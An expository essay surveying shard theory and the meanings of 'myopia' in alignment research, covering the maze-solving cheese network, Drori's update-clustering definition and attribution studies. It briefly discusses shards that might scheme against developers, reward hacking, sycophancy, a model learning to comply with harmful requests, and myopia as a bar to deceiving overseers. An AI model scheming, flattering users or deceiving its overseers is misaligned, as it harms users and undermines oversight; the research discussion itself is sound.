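Suppose the baby can either grab or wait, and a single weight w connects the sight of juice to grabbing. Let x be 1 when juice is in full view and 0 when there is none, and let the probability of grabbing be 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). If w starts at zero, the probability is initially 50% for every x. With η · R set to 1, one rewarded grab with juice in full view raises w to 0.5 and the probability of grabbing the next juice to 62%. A second raises w to about 0.88 and the probability to 71%. After that, the probability is 61% when the bottle is half hidden, so that x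 is 0.5, and still 50% when there is no juice. The new tendency is weaker in situations that less closely resemble the rewarded ones.

Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict what it will see and feel, and so builds a model of its surroundings. At some point it happens to turn around when there is juice behind it. Seeing the juice sets off the reflex, and the baby drinks. This reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, but only in situations where juice is behind it in the baby's model. After many such episodes, the baby has a set of responses that depend on where it believes the juice is, not just on what it can see.

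Later, the baby learns to plan crudely, by predicting what a movement will lead to and making the movement if the prediction includes juice. By then it has other shards, perhaps one for playing with toys and one for being near friendly adults. A baby that turned towards the juice, then towards an adult, then back to the juice would get neither, so learning should favour some way of settling on one plan. Pope and Turner describe this as bidding. When the juice shard is active, it influences the planner in whatever ways have tended to produce plans that ended with juice.

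The same process is supposed to produce adult values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke.

The learner doesn't have to want reward in either example. The baby's responses concern juice because its model of the world represented juice when the reward arrived. Pope and Turner therefore expect most trained agents to pursue things that accompanied reward in training, rather than reward itself.

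### Circuit, subnetwork, heuristic or small agent

The word "shard" covers both the baby's first reflex and its later bids, which are very different. Writers who explain the word tend to focus on one or the other.

Udell and Noosphere89 call shards "behavior-steering computations" that circuits in the network implement. On this reading a shard is a mechanism, so a researcher could try to find the circuit and disable it, and would expect the behaviour to disappear in the relevant contexts. Like a curve detector, the circuit doesn't need to have a goal.

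Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, proposed a more specific reading, in which shards are loosely coupled subnetworks that each produce a behaviour that earned reward in the past. A subnetwork becomes more active the more the current situation resembles those in which its behaviour earned reward. The subnetworks then compete for control through an operation such as softmax. Two might form a coalition if activity in each tends to increase activity in the other.

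Millidge's version has the advantage of being falsifiable, and he describes two ways it could be false. A network could use most of its computation to classify the situation and then produce only the action that suits it, so no behaviours would compete inside it. Or its parts could be so entangled that every reward slightly adjusts all of them, leaving one big circuit. In early 2023, he thought the evidence was mixed. In InceptionV1, later features typically depend on many earlier ones, which looks more like one big circuit. The circuits researchers had found in language models were somewhat more separate, but researchers had hardly studied the insides of large networks trained by reward, which the theory is mainly about.

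A third reading treats shards as heuristics, such as "if there is juice in front of you, grab it". Pope and Turner encourage this reading when they estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. They also state that shards are not full subagents. Turner later explained that he didn't want readers to imagine little people in the head, and guessed that even the most advanced shards would share one model of the world.

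But the entry by Udell and Noosphere89 also allows for shards in large networks that are intelligent enough to negotiate with one another, and suggests that such negotiations might explain why people fail to act on their own decisions. A shard that negotiates would have to anticipate what other shards will do and adjust its behaviour, which makes it much closer to a subagent. Udell himself described individual shards as "pretty dumb" and attributed the more sophisticated strategies to large coalitions of them. One reader of his account doubted that any sophisticated game theory takes place between shards.

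Parts can bid without bargaining, so talk of bidding doesn't settle the matter. According to one account of the lamprey, a simple fish, separate brain regions each specialise in a behaviour such as tracking prey or fleeing a predator. Each region sends a signal whose strength depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state, and another structure lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles. This can work without any region having information about the others.

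Not everyone agrees with Turner that shards share a single model of the world. One commenter argued that the memory "licking the juice tasted sweet" is a small model of the world, since it predicts what licking will lead to. It is also a reason to lick, and so part of a juice shard. A separate memory of adults prompting the child to say "thank you" would contain nothing about how juice tastes. If that is right, each shard has some private beliefs as well as preferences. The same commenter was willing to call even habits subagents, whereas others reserve the word for parts that pursue goals. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "subagent" means, and would remain even if everyone agreed on what happens inside the network.

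The grabbing reflex doesn't meet the earlier conditions for a subagent, because it doesn't select among options according to how well they serve a goal. A shard that negotiates might meet them. The word "shard" can cover both, but someone who learns only that a model is made of shards doesn't know which kind it has. The difference matters for safety because a coalition of negotiating shards might scheme against the model's developers, while a collection of reflexes is unlikely to.

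### Is everything a shard?

In the worked example above, the single weight w meets the definition by itself, because it affects the baby's choice only when juice is in view and it got its present value from similar rewards in the past. Most weights in a network trained by reward also meet the definition to some degree. So does the whole network, if we count all its rewards as similar, because what it does depends on the situation. One researcher could therefore report that a network consists of a single shard and another that it consists of a million, and both reports would fit the definition.

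The definition excludes untrained networks, which have no history of reward, and operations that do the same thing on every input, which aren't contextual. But it is hard to think of a network trained by reward that it would exclude, and those are the networks people want to describe. A critic of the founding essay noticed that replacing "shard" with "value" throughout would lose very little, and Pope and Turner acknowledge that their notion of a value is unusually broad.

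Further limits could help, such as counting a set of computations as a shard only if removing it changes behaviour in one recognisable kind of situation and in no others. Researchers saw this effect when they removed the ski-resort units from a scene classifier. Pope and Turner's definition has no such limit.

Defenders reply that the interesting part of shard theory is its account of how values form and generalise. Evolutionary biology is comparable. Saying that a particular animal trait has an evolutionary history is trivial, because every trait has one, but the theory of how such histories unfold rules out a great deal.

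In response to Udell's overview, one defender of shard theory argued that "a shard made me do it" does not fit every possible result. The example was the experiments in which ordinary people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Shard theory supposes that people have often been rewarded for deferring to figures like him, so his presence activates the same computations. If people became especially obedient around chihuahuas, the theory would make that surprising.

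This is a fair answer, but it depends on deciding in advance which situations are similar. Otherwise, if people turned out to be obedient around small dogs, a theorist could probably find something in their childhoods to explain it. The example also doesn't distinguish shard theory from other accounts of learning, since almost any system that learns from experience will behave similarly in similar situations.

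Turner made a more distinctive prediction about a hypothetical agent that learns to solve mazes in which the exit is red and always somewhere in the right half. He expects the agent to acquire at least two tendencies, one to go right and another to go towards red things, rather than a single goal, such as reaching the exit, that it pursues in every maze. In a new maze, the agent should head for something red if it can see it, and should go right competently if the maze has nothing red in it.

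An experimenter could check this by watching the agent, and a failure would count against the theory. A success would be weaker evidence that the network contains two shards, because a single computation that scored every square by how red it is and how far to the right it lies would produce the same behaviour. Someone would have to look inside the network to tell which it contains. Turner accepts that the theory makes only informal predictions so far, and has written that calling it a theory may have been a mistake.

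### Ngo's charge and Turner's reply

Richard Ngo, a co-author of the theory that treats subagents as pooled probability distributions, is more critical and thinks shard theory isn't even a hypothesis. Many machine learning researchers, especially those who are sceptical of deep learning, already assume that a neural network is a set of heuristics, and he thinks the literal content of shard theory restates that assumption.

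Ngo did think a more useful theory was within reach. Simple heuristics might combine into larger units, and those into still larger ones, with each level more goal-directed than the one below. He noted that the idea goes back at least to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. He complained that advocates of shard theory were so keen to deny that agents maximise a single utility function that they neglected the most interesting problem, how something like a rational agent could develop out of shards.

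Another critic described the same gap as a hole in the middle of the theory. Shards are supposed to begin as rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and end up with beliefs and desires, negotiating with each other. Alignment researchers had long been puzzled about how a whole network might make that change, and the critic argued that shard theory moves the puzzle to the shards inside the network without solving it.

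Turner replied that people who call networks sets of heuristics usually mean collections of shallow statistical rules. He meant heuristics that interlock and gradually build up into intelligence, and he put much more emphasis on the order in which they develop. He also agreed that the gap was substantial. He had stopped writing about the theory partly because he was tired of hearing that everyone already knew it, and partly because he had not yet confirmed his basic suspicion that real networks develop several shards for different situations. He turned instead to experiments on a maze-solving network.

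The difference Turner describes is real, but the juice example doesn't demonstrate it well. The baby turns around, sees the juice and grabs it. Two independent rules, "turn if the juice is behind you" and "grab if it is in front of you", would produce the same sequence, because turning changes what the baby sees. The rules need to be connected inside the baby only if one uses the other's results, as when a planner predicts that turning will trigger the grab. The developmental claim is easier to test. If the account is right, grabbing should appear before turning, and a researcher could look for a similar order in copies of a network saved during training.

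### Chan's appraisal and later definitions

The copy of Udell and Noosphere89's entry on the discussion site LessWrong, *Shard Theory*, lists Lawrence Chan's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, from December 2022, among the critiques. Chan separates the claim that agents are made of shards from eight others, including that shards concern things in the agent's model of the world, that reward is a poor description of what agents pursue, and that developers can reliably shape an agent's values by choosing when to reward it. The separation is useful because someone can accept several of these claims without believing in shards.

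Chan liked the project's ambition and agreed that researchers should model the insides of agents in more detail. But he knew of no precise definition of a shard or procedure for finding one, and he wasn't sure how he would identify one in a network or even in himself.

He also disputed the theory's predictions about training. As developers train agents on a wider range of tasks, fewer things will reliably coincide with reward. In Turner's maze, for example, going towards red would no longer reliably lead to reward if some of the exits were blue. Chan expects broad training to replace such tendencies with strategies that aim at reward more directly.

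In one of his theses, Chan reports that some shards are supposed to pursue their goals strategically in every context, and that these should gradually take over. For example, a shard for staying healthy might steer someone away from a sweet shop, so the shard for sweets never becomes active there, is never rewarded and doesn't grow. In Chan's toy version, each shard has a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities of control. If two shards start with equal scores, each controls behaviour half the time. If rewards then raise only one shard's score, by 3, that shard is in control about 95% of the time. If shards develop this way, a network might be a set of reflexes early in training and come close to having a single goal by the end. Being made of shards would then not prevent a network from having a single dominant goal, though some people hope it does.

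Chan's most concrete evidence comes from small networks that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. These networks represent numbers as waves of a few different frequencies. One small transformer used three to five main frequencies, while a network of another design with a similar number of weights used up to 50. Even transformers with the same design and training data used different frequencies depending on their random starting weights. These networks weren't trained by reward, so they don't test shard theory directly, but they show that the same training events can lead to different computations. If that also happens with reward, knowing an agent's history would not be enough to work out its shards.

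Two more recent versions of the definition treat training history in opposite ways. The LessWrong entry, last edited in January 2026, describes shards as computations that steer behaviour, and mentions reward only in explaining how they grow stronger. Read literally, this would allow the engineer's hand-built network to contain shards, and a researcher could look for them without a record of training. It still doesn't explain how to divide a network's computations into separate shards. Drori's version makes training history central by defining a shard as a recurring pattern in the changes that training by reward makes to the weights. He calls his choices somewhat arbitrary, but they would at least give a researcher something to search for.

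## Can a shard be located in a trained network?

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project Turner supervised, was an early attempt to find something like a shard inside a network. It studied a network that finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network is tiny compared with a current language model, but its situation closely resembles Turner's imaginary maze with the red exit, because two different things had always gone together with reward.

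### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network earlier, for a study of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

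Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. Sometimes the network went to it, and sometimes it ignored the cheese and headed for the top-right corner. To find out what the choice depended on, they ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They called the point where the routes split the decision square.

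Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time using three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

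The network was more likely to reach the cheese when these distances were short. The effect of the third is surprising because an agent that aimed only to reach the cheese quickly would consider the number of steps to it, not how close it was through a wall. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, much as the sight of juice activates the baby's reflex.

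The evidence for that inference is thin. Leaving out the third distance reduces accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. When the researchers repeated the regression on 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, the third distance had no weight in three of them and the opposite effect in a fourth. Leaving out the first distance reduces accuracy much more, to 75.9%. So the network's goal depends on context, but the clearest influence is how close the cheese is to where it was in training.

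### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the area of the maze. The researchers looked at these grids and picked out 11 channels whose high values moved when the cheese moved.

They tested the channels with a form of activation patching, replacing the activations in all 11 with ones from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in a different place, the network should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

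A second test gave a weaker result. The researchers measured how much the move probabilities changed, on average, over every open square in 30 mazes. For comparison, they did the same with 11 other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

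The 0.88% figure should be close to zero if these channels carry only the cheese's position, but it is about 70% of the figure for cheese in a random place. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They point out that an average over all squares can't distinguish many small changes from a few large ones at important squares. Even so, the 11 channels seem to carry other information about the maze.

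In the most striking experiment, the researchers set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The network often went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation instead of to the cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure the effect of their edits, the researchers removed the cheese, chose a target square, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to it. Over all targets in 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. With step probabilities of that size, the chance of walking a ten-step route without a wrong move is about 1.3% in the first case and 2.6% in the second, so the measure is strict. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than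 either edit, so the network must have other ways of finding cheese that the researchers had not identified.

### Seeing the cheese and wanting it

The 11 channels might represent where the cheese is without being what makes the network go there. Similarly, blindfolding someone who likes juice will stop them reaching for it because they can't see it, even though they still like it.

Another experiment suggests that the channels are closer to perception. The researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference in activations as a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes the effect was the same as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the network more likely to go for it. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its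 position in the first maze. These results are what we would expect if the vector represents seeing cheese at a particular place. In Pope and Turner's account, a juice shard also includes whatever turns the sight of juice into a movement. The corresponding part of the maze network is probably in later layers, and Mini and colleagues did not trace it.

They did not locate the corner-seeking tendency either. They built a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version in which the path reached further into the corner. Adding this vector made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced both effects, so the two tendencies can change somewhat independently. But this doesn't establish that there are two shards, because a single computation could use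 both the cheese and the corner as inputs, as with Turner's red exit, and a researcher could change either input alone.

The study also did not test whether either tendency came from particular rewards. Such a test would face the same problem as in the example of the juice and sugar shards. Every reward in training was for reaching cheese near the top-right corner, so if all those events count as similar, cheese-seeking and corner-seeking belong to a single shard. The experiments support the claim that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, and they partly locate the machinery for one of those goals. Calling that machinery a shard also makes a claim about its training history, and the experiments provide no evidence for that claim.

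### Drori's definition

Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* starts from the reinforcement history and gives a computable meaning to two phrases in Pope and Turner's definition, "contextually activated computations" and "similar historical reinforcement events".

For the first, he uses directions in parameter space. If a network had only three weights, we could plot it as a point in ordinary space, and a direction would be a way of changing the three weights in fixed proportions. The same idea applies to a network with millions of weights. Drori takes it from research on parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights θ as a sum of components, each as long as the full list of weights:

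θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The aim is to find components such that only a few matter for any one input. If a network both adds numbers and completes rhymes, a good decomposition might let us subtract the rhyming component without affecting the sums. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of the methods that Drori mentions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings.

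A newer version works on a small language model with 67 million weights and four layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require the components to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to include only a few that matter for any given input. The output must also survive the removal of any combination of the others, including one that an adversarial procedure picks to do the most damage. To keep the cost down, they break each weight matrix W into pieces that each read from one direction v in the activations and write to one direction u:

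W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₖvₖᵀ

One pair of these pieces detects "it" together with a verb such as "is". The researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emotions. They note, however, that calling such pieces the network's real mechanisms assumes that mechanisms of this kind exist in networks larger than toy examples.

A component that matters for only some inputs could reasonably be called a "contextually activated computation". But the method analyzes only the finished weights, so it can't show whether reward produced the component. A component that detects "it is" also hardly counts as a value.

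To define "similar historical reinforcement events", Drori represents each event by the weight update it caused. Two updates are similar if they belong to the same cluster, and an update may belong to several clusters. He finds the clusters by training a sparse autoencoder on the updates instead of on activations.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an update Δ and gives a score to each of many learned directions, with most scores equal to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the update from the directions d and their scores f:

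Δ ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

In a common version, training adjusts both parts to reduce the error in rebuilding the update, plus a penalty on the scores:

‖Δ − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

With a larger λ, the autoencoder uses fewer directions for each update but rebuilds it less accurately. The updates that score above zero on a direction form one cluster, and Drori calls the direction itself a shard.

Suppose a network has three weights. Rewards for drinking juice always change them in the proportions (5, 0, 1), and rewards for playing with toys always change them in the proportions (0, 3, 1). An update that combines the two might be (5, 3, 2). A good autoencoder would learn the two directions and reconstruct the combined update as their sum, so the network would have a juice shard and a toy shard.

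Drori calls his definitions of both phrases somewhat arbitrary, though he thinks clustering updates is a natural choice. The definitions affect how many shards a network has. A method that put each update in exactly one cluster could give (5, 3, 2) its own cluster, and the same network would then have three shards.

His directions also differ from the components in parameter decomposition, which add up to the whole network. Directions learned from updates add up, at best, to what training by reward changed. If a circuit in a language model had a weight of 2 before that training and 2.1 afterwards, the shard would account for only the added 0.1, and subtracting it would leave the circuit almost intact. The direction would be a good record of what the rewards did, but only a small part of the computation that steers the model's behaviour.

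### Three obstacles

Drori lists three reasons why the search might not work, all due to the size of the updates:

- Storing enough updates takes too much memory. An update contains one number per weight, so at four bytes per number it takes up about 14 megabytes for the maze network and 28 gigabytes for a language model with 7 billion weights.
- The autoencoder itself is too big to train. Each direction is as long as an update, so 1,000 directions for the same language model would require 7 trillion numbers in the decoder alone.
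- It may take too many directions to rebuild each update. He has in mind about 100 per update, as in ordinary sparse autoencoders.

To save memory, he suggests studying only some of the weights, or training the autoencoder during the reinforcement learning and keeping only the latest updates. For the second problem, he points to L3D, a method that compresses the directions. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) developed L3D in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* to decompose gradients that show how a network's weights would have to change to move its output for one input towards its output for another.

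L3D recovered the known parts of several toy networks almost perfectly. The researchers also used it to find 100 directions in one attention block of a language model with 8 million weights, trained on children's stories. Most of these directions seemed interpretable. For example, one affected how the model continued "Once upon", and another how it continued "Thank". But all 100 together left a reconstruction error of 40%. The gradients L3D used also came from a finished network, so they don't show which rewards produced that network.

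Drori hopes that the third problem won't arise, and cites *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues. They compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. When they repeated reinforcement learning but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the resulting model was nearly identical to the one from the first run.

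Mukherjee and colleagues found that many of the numbers in the total change are zero, but Drori needs a different kind of sparsity, in which each update is a combination of a few shared directions. If every update changed the same fifth of the weights but in unrelated proportions, most of the numbers would be zero and the autoencoder would still fail. A single direction would be enough if every update changed all the weights in the same proportions, even though none of the numbers would be zero.

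Reward may not cause the sparsity, either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 90% of weights stayed unchanged after supervised fine-tuning on answers the model was already likely to give, but only about 7% did after preference training on unfamiliar answers.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that the sparsity is largely a surface effect. Language models usually store their weights in a format with only two or three significant digits, so small changes disappear when the software rounds them. Using a measure designed for this format, they found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, which makes each change bigger, most of the sparsity disappeared. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a single update can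 be lost to rounding while a more precise copy of the weights, kept during training, still accumulates the changes. Anyone trying Drori's method should therefore collect updates from the precise copy, where far fewer values may be zero.

Zhu and colleagues also compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The location of the changes therefore depends partly on the starting model, and a researcher couldn't separate a shard for mathematics from a shard for coding just by listing which weights changed. The changes might still differ in direction, because one run can increase a weight that another decreases.

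Other results on the structure of the changes are mixed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the change to each weight matrix had nearly full rank, so rebuilding it exactly would take almost as many simple uvᵀ pieces as its size allows. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the largest piece dominates the effect on reasoning. Both can be true if the other pieces are numerous but have little effect on reasoning. Neither result shows how many directions thousands of separate updates have in common, so the third obstacle remains unresolved.

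### Tracing behaviour back to training

No published study appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on reinforcement-learning updates as Drori suggested. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) did something similar with supervised fine-tuning. He fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 instructions and answers, computed each example's gradient (how it would change the 2.2 million trainable weights), and learned 500 directions, or atoms, that could rebuild these gradients in compressed form. He then scored each atom's coherence, the average similarity between the gradients of the examples that used it most.

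Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures. The clearest ones corresponded to kinds of task, such as correcting grammar or doing simple arithmetic. He then added five atoms to the model's weights, or subtracted them, at several strengths. The table shows how often the model produced the relevant behaviour before the change, and the highest and lowest rates he could reach:

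| Behaviour | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Blocks of code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

These results are useful for Drori's proposal because they show that directions learned from training gradients can control behaviour, even when nobody specifies which behaviours to look for. But a tendency to use bulleted lists is quite different from a value, and Rosser notes that his atoms capture types of task rather than finer preferences. Some of the suppression may also be due to damage, since the model became incoherent at high strengths of the yes-or-no atom. Counting shards this way is also a problem, because grammar correction appeared as three separate atoms and writing code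 as five. Weakening the sparsity penalty tenfold also raised the number of examples per atom from about 100 to about 2,500.

Work on actual reinforcement-learning updates has so far been coarser. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the main directions of change drifted more over time when a model learned to exploit flaws in its scoring than in ordinary training. This difference helps distinguish training runs, but it doesn't identify a part of the finished network.

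The best evidence that a particular behaviour came from particular training events comes from OLMo 2, a language model whose developers published its training data. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found that the model sometimes complied with a harmful request followed by a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, although it refused the same request without one. The model learned this during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains it on pairs of answers to make the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Before that stage, it almost always refused both versions.

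To find the cause, the researchers computed the average difference in activations between the accepted and rejected answer for each of 378,341 pairs. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction of the unwanted behaviour, a method related to persona vectors. Some of the pairs associated with this behaviour were mislabelled, with a harmful answer accepted and a refusal rejected. When the researchers retrained the model from the earlier stage, removing 30,000 of the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%.

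This behaviour meets much of the definition of a shard. It depends on context, and retraining provides direct evidence that it came from a group of similar events. But Xiao and Aranguri identified training data and a direction in the activations, not the set of weights that produces the behaviour. It is also debatable whether the events were reinforcement. Mukherjee and colleagues count preference optimisation as reinforcement learning, but it adjusts the model directly from preference pairs, without giving the model's answers a separate reward.

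Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, makes the role of reward less certain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which the learned reward picks up bias from human preferences and training amplifies it. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how far training examples point in a sycophantic direction and found that preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than the supervised data used earlier. More generally, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning usually establishes the values that Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models express, and that later preference training rarely changes them much. If only reward can produce shards, searching for shards would miss most of the values these models have learned.

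Similar events can also be hard to recognise. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that preference data with no obvious connection to sycophancy could pass it on from the models that wrote the answers. Someone sorting the training examples by subject would have no reason to group the ones that pass on sycophancy. Drori's approach has an advantage here, because it clusters the updates by their effect on the weights and so might group these examples correctly.

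### What would count against shards

The simplest bad result would be an autoencoder that can't rebuild the updates from a few directions. If each update needed thousands of directions, rewards would be adjusting almost everything a little, as in the "one big circuit" that Millidge thought would falsify his version of the theory.

Tidy directions might come from the starting model, so finding them would not be enough for success. To check, a researcher could train a second copy with the rewards assigned at random and run the same analysis on it. If the second copy's directions were just as tidy and steered behaviour just as well, the original directions would be little evidence of what the model had learned from the real rewards. Zhu and colleagues found overlap between training runs, which makes this a serious possibility.

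Subtracting a shard's direction from the finished weights should also change behaviour more in some contexts than in others, because a shard is a contextually activated computation that steers the network. If the events in its cluster are its source, retraining the network without them should change the behaviour, at least in degree. Xiao and Aranguri's experiment shows that this second test is practical, at least for one behaviour.

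Researchers could first try the method on a model they had deliberately trained to have a particular tendency. Failure would be strong evidence against the method, but success would be weaker evidence for it, because *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how easily researchers can interpret a planted tendency depends strongly on how they trained it in.

The maze network would be a good place to begin, because it is small and its two tendencies are easy to observe. Its original training would have to change to reward both reaching cheese far from the corner and reaching the corner when there is no cheese. If shards form as Pope and Turner describe, the updates should separate into at least two directions, and subtracting the corner direction should leave a network that still goes for cheese. If both kinds of reward strengthened the same directions, and no subtraction removed one tendency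 without the other, the network's weights would not contain separate shards for the two goals seen in its behaviour.

A defender of shard theory could reasonably blame one such failure on the autoencoder, since Drori's choices are partly arbitrary and another method might have found the shards. That reply would be less convincing if several methods failed on the same network, especially if the researchers had agreed beforehand on what each method should find.

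## Does "myopic" describe the training, the goal, the computation or the behaviour?

Someone who says that a network contains a shard expects to find something in its weights, whereas "myopic" means that the network lacks concern for the future. A researcher can't remove a concern that isn't there to see what changes, so a useful definition must describe what the network would do or compute if it had that concern.

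### A word that its users declined to define

The earliest use of "myopic" that forum readers traced is in Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019). Hubinger described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question and ignores any long-term consequences. He wanted a safety property that developers could verify by inspecting a model, because verifying a property of its behaviour would mean testing every input. Myopia appealed to him because a myopic model would have no reason to deceive its overseers.

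Hubinger compared this to a stop gradient, an instruction in neural network software to treat some quantity as a constant when calculating weight updates. Suppose the weights θ affect the loss by two routes, so that the loss is L(θ, θ). Ordinary gradient descent accounts for both routes, but with a stop gradient on the second, it accounts only for the first.

A month later, Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) connected the idea to how beliefs work. When our beliefs don't match the world, we change the beliefs. A weather forecaster with enough power could also improve their record by making the weather more predictable, but we want training to improve the forecasts and leave the weather alone. Demski called this one-way adjustment "directionality" and thought that it, myopia and stop gradients were views of the same phenomenon.

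He had also warned, in a comment on Hubinger's post, that a system with a short horizon can still be harmful. A system that cared only about the next second would use up all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it achieve its goal in the other half.

Demski then wrote a follow-up titled as a definition of myopia, but one reader complained that it didn't contain one and that they had no idea what he meant by the word. Demski replied that he was using "myopia" as a "focusing object", and that any definition, including his own, was probably too hasty.

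His follow-up did contain some formal proposals. In one, fₙ(i) is the weight of reward i in decision n. If all rewards count equally, every weight is 1. In the extreme case, which he called absolute myopia, fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. Tuesday's reward then has no weight in Monday's decision, so the system would not give up a reward of 1 on Monday to gain 10 on Tuesday.

A commenter on *Steering Behaviour*, a 2022 post about testing language models for myopia, suspected that it wasn't clear what non-myopic behaviour meant. LessWrong's topic page *Myopia* describes myopia as short-sightedness in planning and decision-making, but that description doesn't settle whether a particular network is myopic.

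### Five things the word can mean

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for five properties:

| Property | What has it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of zero | An objective | Only the current reward counts |
| Myopic training | A training process | Training adjusts each step only for its own immediate loss or reward |
| Cognitive myopia | A computation | It doesn't represent or reason about the future |
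| Value myopia | A goal | It places no value on future states, rewards or prediction accuracy |
| Consequence-blindness | A way of choosing outputs | It disregards the effects of those outputs |

The last three come from *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, which LessWrong lists as a July 2023 post by janus. According to the post, GPT-4 wrote most of the text from a person's ideas and under that person's direction.

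A discount factor γ multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ. If γ is 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its value, and if γ is 0, it counts for nothing. Alignment researchers often call γ = 0 a "discount rate of zero", but economists use that phrase to mean that the future counts as much as the present.

A system can have any of these properties without having all the others:

- A developer can set the discount factor to zero in each learner's objective, then keep whichever learners earned the most over a month. The objective is short-sighted, but the training process as a whole is not.
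- Myopic training can produce a model with long-term goals. Demski notes that a network could give myopic answers throughout training while holding less myopic values, much as an employee who wants to run the company in ten years may do each day's work as well as possible.
- A model that predicts chess moves may care only about its next prediction and still reason several moves ahead, because good players choose moves that way. It has value myopia without cognitive myopia.
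- A young squirrel that has never seen a winter may bury nuts without thinking about winter at all. Its computation is short-sighted, but its behaviour provides for the future.
- A model may publish a forecast each morning of whether the shops will run out of bread that day, and care only about today's score. If it predicts a shortage because the prediction will cause a rush on the shops, it has value myopia without consequence-blindness.

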